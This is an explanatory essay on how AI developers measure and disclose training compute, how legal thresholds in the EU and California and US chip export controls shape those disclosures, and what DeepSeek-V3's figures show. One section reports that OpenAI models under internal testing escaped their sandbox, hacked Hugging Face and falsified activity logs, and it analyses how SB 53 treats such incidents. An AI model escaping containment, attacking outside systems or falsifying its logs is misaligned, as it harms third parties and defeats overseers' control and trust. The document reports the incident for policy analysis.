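# Why AI developers understate, overstate or obscure their training compute

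## What is a training compute figure, and how can it mislead?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Modern models need so many that people write the totals in powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. It also explains that lawmakers in the EU and the US have used training compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny because models that took more compute to train have tended to be more capable.

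Developers usually don't disclose their training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes reporting it as unusual and adds that developers who do report it seldom explain their method. The figures in circulation are therefore a mix of official statements and outsiders' estimates, along with spending totals and chip counts that people treat as equivalent to compute.

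### Two ways to calculate it

Training compute figures can mislead partly because writers often use "FLOPs" for both FLOP, which is a total, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second), which is a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

The usual way to estimate a model's training compute starts from its size. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer makes a forward pass through the model to produce a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. It then makes a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters, which costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

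C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, has enough detail to try this out. The model has 70 billion parameters and saw 15 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers' own estimate is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher. Erben and colleagues found a similar gap for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed count 4.06 × 10^25. The formula ignores some operations that grow with the length of the text, but for most purposes it is good enough.

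The formula gives a badly wrong answer if someone uses the wrong N. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so N should be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists an open model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active count, but 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times as much, with the total count.

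The alternative is to start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The main training run for Apertus took around 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU, the type of chip used, running for an hour), or 2.16 × 10^10 chip-seconds. The chips belong to the same generation as Nvidia's H100, whose peak speed Erben and colleagues put at close to 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, the run would have used 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider has to guess the utilisation. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. At 30%, the estimate for Apertus is 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the developers' own number. At 50%, it is 1.08 × 10^25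 FLOP, which would put Apertus over the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, even though nobody has misled anyone.

When developers disclose enough to use both methods, the results are usually fairly close. Erben and colleagues compared 23 such estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. The error can be much larger when developers disclose little. Epoch AI labels its entries "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, nine times out of ten. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, which people often cite in compute comparisons, is labelled speculative.

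### What goes into the count

A developer with perfect records would still have to decide which operations to include. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, counts compute that contributes to the finished model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate private synthetic data (text that another model writes for training), even data the developer discards. The Commission excludes exploratory experiments, evaluations and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to copy. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

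These choices can change a compute figure substantially. In a joint article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model. Counting the compute used to train a teacher model can make a far larger difference. DistilBERT, an early model trained to copy a larger one, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed about 3% of the compute, so its own figure greatly understates the compute behind its abilities.

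The Commission also allows an error margin of 30% either way, so a developer could report 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 × 10^25.

### Five quantities that get mixed up

Most people use "training compute" to mean the FLOP in the final training run, the run that produced the released model. News coverage tends to focus on money and chips instead.

The monetary cost of the final run is the figure most easily mistaken for training compute. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small open model, gives a compute figure of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and a cost of about €500,000, assuming a GPU-hour costs €2. Halving the rental price would halve the cost without changing the FLOP figure.

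Cluster size, the number of chips, measures capacity. The AI company xAI had 100,000 H100s running at its Memphis site in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. But we can't tell from the chip count alone how long any one training run lasted, or how many of the chips were doing something else.

R&D compute is everything a company spends on computation to develop models, including experiments, data generation and unsuccessful runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) worked out how much of this spending goes to final runs at three companies.

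| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals come from the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took the FLOP of each released model, mostly from Epoch's database, and converted it to GPU-hours using the chip-time formula in reverse. They multiplied the GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Because a company pays for a model's development some months before release, they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

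The percentages are less exact than they look. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo family MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%. The OpenAI total is even less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024. Those documents included projections for the rest of the year, and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. The percentages are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of actual FLOP was probably higher.

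The broad pattern still seems sound, and the Swiss team's newer model supports it with figures that don't depend on estimated prices. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports roughly 2 million GPU-hours in logged production runs, compared with the 9 million the project received in total, although the 2 million excludes post-training (the tuning that follows pre-training) and some unlogged phases.

Depending on what "train" means, OpenAI spent either about $500 million or about $5 billion training its models in 2024. A company can choose the figure that suits it without saying anything untrue. One that wants to look thrifty can quote the cost of the final run, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with its widely repeated figure for its V3 model, and one that wants to look formidable can quote R&D compute.

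Total spending is an even broader measure. Epoch AI, working from reports in *The Information*, put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including staff and the cost of serving customers. Even a figure for compute alone can include more than training. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which has to cover running models for users as well as building them.

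### Understating, overstating and blurring

A developer understates its training compute when it gives a figure or an impression lower than the true figure, and overstates it when it gives one that is higher. It obscures its training compute when it leaves the true figure uncertain, whether by staying silent or by giving a wide range, a ratio or a substitute measure such as the number of chips. These definitions include impressions because a developer can understate its compute without publishing a wrong number.

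Larkspur, a hypothetical developer, used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its new model. Of that, 5 × 10^25 went to pre-training and 3 × 10^25 to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets scores for its answers. Larkspur used another 4 × 10^26 FLOP on experiments and abandoned runs.

Larkspur could publish a false number, say 4 × 10^25. This is the crudest option, and the riskiest if outsiders can download the model, count its parameters and find out how much data it was trained on. But a modest discrepancy isn't necessarily a lie. Two methods, both used honestly, can give quite different figures, and someone may only have guessed the utilisation wrong.

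A developer could also publish a figure that is true but selective. For the same model, it could accurately say "Pre-training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP" or "We used nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to develop this model", which is almost ten times as much. A reader who takes the first figure for the whole training run will underestimate the compute used, and one who compares the second with a rival's final run will greatly overestimate how much this model's final run used.

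"Less than 10^26 FLOP" and "several times our previous model" are examples of vague figures. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 FLOP, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His statement gives no figure for any particular model, but it is still useful because it corrected outside estimates that had been too high. A rounded figure, by contrast, can still be clear. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose about pretraining, accepts a compute figure with one significant digit as proper disclosure, and 8 × 10^25 would not confuse anyone about Larkspur's model.

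Finally, Larkspur could release the model with a page of test scores and no mention of compute. This hides the figure best if Larkspur also withholds other facts from which outsiders could estimate it, such as the number of parameters, training tokens and chip-hours. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories also rarely share their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

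### Who is reading

A high figure can help or hurt a developer, depending on who sees it. A regulator will tend to infer that the model is capable and possibly dangerous and, as Heim and Koessler point out, that the developer has the money to cope with extra duties. Officials who enforce export controls on advanced chips will be more interested in the hardware. By the chip-time formula, performing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes roughly 3,200 H100-class chips. If the developer is in a country that cannot legally buy them, the officials will want to know where they came from.

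Investors may take a large compute figure as a sign that a company can afford to compete at the frontier, or that it is spending their money very fast. A researcher choosing between job offers probably sees a company with plenty of chips for experiments. Rivals can learn the most from the figure. If they can estimate the model's active parameter count, N, they can divide the compute by 6N to estimate the amount of training data. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard both architecture and dataset size as proprietary. Rivals can also compare the figure with the model's test scores to judge how efficiently the developer trains. Members of the public are likely to read a big number as a sign of power, danger or heavy electricity use. The Apertus team put the electricity use of its 70-billion-parameter model's main training run at about 5 gigawatt-hours.

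A developer can disclose different things to different audiences. The European Commission can require information from developers, expects them to document the assumptions behind their compute estimates, and commits to protecting trade secrets in what it receives. Larkspur could give the Commission a careful estimate of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, along with its assumptions, and say nothing in public. Outsiders would then be unable to tell whether it had told the regulator anything. A precise disclosure to one audience may also leave out the figure another audience wants. MiniMax and Z.ai told stock-market investors how much they spent on R&D compute, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the training FLOP for some of the companies' models.

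## What does a developer lose by crossing a legal compute threshold?

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a law presumes or declares that extra duties apply. The two most important thresholds in December 2026 are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California, whose law served as a model for New York and Illinois. A developer near either threshold has a legal reason to understate its compute only if it would lose something by being above it. How much it would lose depends heavily on what it has trained before and how much money it makes.

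### The European line

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU) if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total follows the Commission's counting rules and includes later training stages. Larkspur's model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the threshold.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to each model above the threshold, on top of lighter ones for every general-purpose model on the EU market, such as keeping technical documentation. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the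 developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Commission is the main reader of the compute figure. Developers have to record training compute in their technical documentation, and officials can ask to see it even for models below the threshold. The public gets a list of the models classed as posing systemic risk, without their training compute. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving officials incorrect or misleading information carries the same maximum fine, so a developer that hides a crossing risks as large a penalty as one that ignores the duties that follow from it. The Commission allows a 30% error margin, so a developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could in good faith report 9.5 × 10^24, which is below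 the threshold.

### The American line

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", as a law-firm briefing, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), also notes. The definition doesn't mention experiments, abandoned runs or synthetic data. The 4 × 10^26 FLOP that Larkspur used for experiments therefore doesn't count toward the total, and its model is below California's threshold.

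Training one frontier model makes a company a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. Some duties apply to the company as a whole, while others recur with each model.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large frontier developers | The developer (one framework for all its frontier models) |
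| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The developer, for its frontier models |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | All frontier developers | The developer |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | The developer |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts | All frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
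| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | Large frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Incidents involving a frontier model |

The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

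None of the documents in the table has to contain a compute figure. A transparency report must give the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but a developer can leave out FLOP and still comply fully. Each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. But the advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

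A company that privately decided its model took 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, would not have to file a form stating that figure, and an outside estimate within a factor of three could hardly prove it wrong. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. Its criteria include whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether a developer can know its status before training starts.

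AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York and Illinois laws with California's as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's SB 53. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Large developers will also have to identify themselves to officials through a registration process that the state has already opened, so a crossing will be harder to keep secret than in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting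 in 2028, as the law's distinctive feature. An auditor with access to training records could check a developer's compute total, which nobody outside the company can do now.

### A large developer's next model

A company that earns several billion dollars a year and has already trained a model on 3 × 10^26 FLOP would still need a framework, a whistleblower channel and regular summaries for the state under SB 53, whatever it does next. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" such a model, or has started to, and the definition has no expiry date.

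If the company trains its next model with only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the duties in the lower part of the table don't apply to that model. The company needn't publish a transparency report or summarise the risk assessments. If the model causes a critical safety incident, the statute encourages a report but doesn't require one. As worded, the statute's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's "frontier models" wouldn't cover claims about this model either.

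A developer probably gains little by avoiding the transparency report requirement. It can meet the requirement with a system card, a long document about a model's testing and safety, and leading companies were already publishing these with their models before the law existed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

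Avoiding incident reporting could matter more, because a company can't know in advance how embarrassing an incident will be. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If its count includes every stage that the statute counts, those models carry no transparency or incident duties under SB 53. Anthropic still publishes system cards for its models, so avoiding paperwork can't be a large part of what it gains from a low figure.

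Staying below the threshold is also harder than it sounds, because a new version's total includes the compute used to train the versions it was built on. If Larkspur added 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to its 8 × 10^25 FLOP model, the new version would total 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and be a frontier model. A company that keeps improving the same base model will eventually cross the threshold unless it starts again with a new base model. Staying below 10^26 FLOP also doesn't help in Europe, where 9 × 10^25 FLOP is nine times the threshold.

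### A first crossing

In California, a small company generally has less to fear than a large one from crossing the threshold for the first time. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains its first frontier model becomes a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish a page of basic facts, report critical incidents, treat whistleblowers properly and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework, and the $1 million penalty doesn't apply to it.

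A company that already earns more than $500 million and has never trained a frontier model has the most to lose, because a single training run would trigger everything in the table. The revenue test counts affiliates, so this could be a small AI laboratory inside a bank or a retailer. It would have to act early, since a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a run it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers fear a "regulatory cliff" that rewards companies for staying just under the compute or revenue line. Such a company does face a cliff, but a start-up would face a smaller change at the compute threshold and a larger one if its revenue later passes $500 million.

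Even a company that never crosses the threshold has some work to do. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to catalogue every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate each one's cumulative compute.

The EU has no revenue test, so even a small developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on all the systemic-risk duties. A developer that releases its model openly also loses an exemption from some of the ordinary documentation duties. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, used about two-thirds of the threshold amount (6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, by its team's estimate). For a project of that size, a few months of extra testing and paperwork would be a serious burden.

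### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it costs to comply with SB 53, but that cost can be roughly compared with the cost of a training run large enough to cross the threshold. At 40% utilisation, an H100-class chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes around 69 million GPU-hours. This would cost between $104 million and $208 million at the rental prices that Denain and Wu used, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

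If compliance takes ten full-time staff at $300,000 each, it costs $3 million a year. This figure is invented, but only a large error in it would change the result.

| | Cost of a run that just reaches the line | $3 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| California, 10^26 FLOP | $104–208 million | 1.4–2.9% |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | $10–21 million | 14–29% |

Even with three times the staff, compliance would cost less than 10% as much as the cheapest training run that crosses California's threshold. A $1 million fine would be at most 1% of that run's cost. Both percentages are lower when measured against all of a developer's R&D compute spending, since the final run is usually a minority of it. In Europe, the same team would be a noticeable expense for a company just reaching the threshold, and the €15 million fine could exceed the cost of the run. The largest developers risk a European fine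 of 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales.

Delay can cost far more than staff. If a cluster of 100,000 chips stands idle for a week, at $2 per GPU-hour the developer loses about $34 million, although it could probably use the chips for other work. SB 53 has no waiting period or approval step, so it shouldn't cause such delays directly, but stricter safeguards might. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its new security measures for training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and need a meaningful amount of compute. OpenAI adopted those measures without SB 53 requiring them, so they suggest what a tougher law might cost but are little evidence of what the present one costs.

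### The indirect costs

A large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, so the Attorney General can enforce what used to be voluntary promises. The developer must also avoid materially misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A cautious legal department will respond by promising less in the framework, but the developer will still face some legal risk.

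Incident reports expose a company to limited publicity. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain them through records requests. They go to legislators and the governor, possibly with passages that companies consider trade secrets blacked out. A developer worried about headlines has more to fear from a leak or a whistleblower than from the filing.

Companies have so far avoided mandatory audits in California. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold, to address opponents' concerns. California has since passed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

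That could change quickly. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. They aren't law yet, but a developer planning a large run now has to consider the duties that may apply when the model comes out, and California could easily impose the new ones on companies it already classes as frontier developers. This gives a company some reason to stay out of that class even if being in it is only a small burden today. The reason is weaker if the proposals pass as the governor describes them, because Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to baseline standards for all AI companies, which a small compute total wouldn't do much to avoid.

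Falling outside SB 53's reporting requirements doesn't fully protect a developer from state scrutiny. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2026 over an incident that, according to state officials, the law didn't require the company to report.

### Did the compute line keep SB 53 from applying?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for required reporting to the state, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

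"Threshold" here could mean 10^26 FLOP or a level of harm. Snow's office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which suggests the second meaning. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the same explanation, saying that developers need only report incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic damage, and that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

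SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Only this fourth category has an exclusion for evaluations, and it applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the deception.

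OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. An investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the models had falsified some of their activity logs. It was published in late August, after Snow had given his view to the Assembly. So there is a decent argument that the fourth category applied. The argument is weakest on the last requirement, that the deception materially raised the risk of a disaster on the scale the statute describes. The statute lists an autonomous cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, but a break-in at one company falls far short of a billion dollars of damage.

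This matters only if at least one of the models was a frontier model. OpenAI hasn't published the models' training compute, so nobody outside the company can be certain that they passed 10^26 FLOP. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for incident reports. If she meant compute, Epoch AI's estimates contradict her, since they put xAI's Grok 4 above 10^26 FLOP before SB 53 became law.

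State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that the incident would have been covered by SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so Wiener's view makes sense only if he thinks that OpenAI's models exceeded it and that the problem with SB 53 was something other than its threshold.

The November recommendations are consistent with that reading but don't confirm it. According to the governor's office's summary, they would expand incident reporting and extend independent testing to every stage of training. None of the listed proposals would change the 10^26 threshold. On this evidence, the definition of harm was enough to exclude the incident from the reporting rules as state officials applied them. It is unclear whether the compute threshold would also have excluded it.

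### Why would a developer ask for stricter rules?

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which suggests that developers do not simply want to avoid regulation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

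The company lobbied against the bill in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim describe its position after the governor signed as soft support, with a warning about a patchwork of state laws. They count Anthropic as an early proponent. Legislators also made concessions while drafting SB 53, which shows that someone's opposition had an effect.

One can read the August request as real support. The proposed definition of a serious incident closely matches what OpenAI's models had just done, so OpenAI would have been among the first companies with an incident to report under the amended law. It had also begun paying for stricter security. A company that accepts that expense has an honest reason to want the same rule for everyone, because competitors that skip the precautions would otherwise gain an advantage.

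A less flattering reading is that the request is self-interested. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argues that a company of OpenAI's size can absorb these costs while competitors may not be able to. The request might also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer.

How much the rules would burden competitors depends on who has to follow them. If only large frontier developers must monitor their models, the duty applies to companies with over $500 million in revenue, most of which can afford it. If all frontier developers must do so, as they must now report incidents, the burden would be much heavier for a start-up crossing the threshold for the first time. Neither version would apply to rivals below 10^26 FLOP, so the rules would only partly protect established developers from competition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's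 latest models fell outside SB 53's definition, even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both readings can be true, and we can't infer from either how OpenAI would count its own FLOP. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still prefer a counting method that puts its next model below the threshold if the model is close to it. But the request does rule out the simplest version of the regulatory motive, in which developers treat every new duty as a loss. A company may gain more from a rule that also binds its rivals than it loses by complying.

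## How do chip export controls shape what developers say?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gives Chinese developers a reason besides legal thresholds to be cautious about compute figures. A large training run needs many fast chips, so a Chinese company that publishes a large figure invites questions about which chips it used and how it got them.

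### The rules in late 2026

According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Washington bars exports to China of Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin. The rules for the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, H200 and H800, have changed several times. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips, and could legally sell it there until the US tightened its rules in October 2023. In 2026 Washington began allowing H200 sales in exchange for a 25% share, but US conditions have complicated approvals and Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy.

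Chinese companies have also rented chips that they couldn't import. The investor Stephen Wu told reporters that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. US officials also feared that Chinese firms were buying the chips through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*).

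A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, says its rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned customers. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

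"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 units, so the limit is around 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many would take about four months to repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power for experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly.

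The rule makes it riskier for a company to talk about training in particular. The Commerce Department aims to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in using US chips to train advanced models, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*. A Chinese developer that names a Blackwell cluster in its technical report would give officials evidence of such training. It might regret even an old admission, because the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier remote access, according to Morrison Foerster. A company that rented chips in Malaysia last spring and thought this was legal now has a reason not to mention it.

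### What a compute figure gives away

If Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, had its headquarters in Shanghai, it would find it awkward to explain how it trained a model of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, training that model in 90 days takes about 26,000 H100-class chips. Under the same assumptions, a model of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take fewer than 1,000, and the company could plausibly have bought that many H800s while they were legal. The pressure to understate compute therefore grows with the size of the run, and a small developer may feel none.

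Larkspur's easiest option is to report the training FLOP and leave out the chips. Readers could not then tell whether it used 26,000 H100s for three months, fewer Blackwells, or a Huawei cluster for most of a year.

*China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Moonshot got round Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If that's right, naming the chips would have exposed Moonshot to trouble with both governments.

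### DeepSeek-V3's numbers

DeepSeek was unusually open about V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. It also breaks down the GPU-hours and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
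| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states directly below the figures that they cover only V3's official training and exclude earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The $5.6 million is therefore an estimate of the final run's cost, based on an assumed rental price for the chips.

The GPU-hours can be checked against the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

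C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware method starts from 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. An H800 has roughly the same peak speed as an H100, close to 10^15 FLOP/s, so the cluster could have performed about 10^25 FLOP at full speed. For the two methods to agree, the chips must have run at about 33% utilisation, which is within Epoch AI's typical range. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is about twice as high, so by that standard utilisation was nearer 17%.)

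*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's GPU-hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is 11.1 times as many. By the 6ND formula, Llama also took 11.6 times as many FLOP, so the two companies got almost the same amount of work out of each GPU-hour. V3's figure looks surprisingly low because the model uses few parameters at a time, and DeepSeek didn't need to claim exceptional speed from its chips.

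This is decent evidence that the figures are honest, but not proof. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but we have only DeepSeek's word for the number of training tokens. A company that wanted to hide half of a run could halve both the tokens and the hours it reported, and the figures would still be consistent.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tries to check DeepSeek's figures while relying less on the company's own claims. It assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb that gives V3 about 13.4 trillion tokens, and estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and roughly 2.5 million GPU-hours. The estimate is close to what DeepSeek reported, but I wouldn't rely much on the rule, because it would give 5.7 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's later V4-Flash, and the company reports 32 trillion.

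In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers published a paper in *Nature* about R1, a reasoning model built on V3. They reported an even lower training cost of $294,000, based on 147,000 H800 GPU-hours (about 5% of V3's total) at the same $2 per hour. That covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Training both models would cost about $5.9 million.

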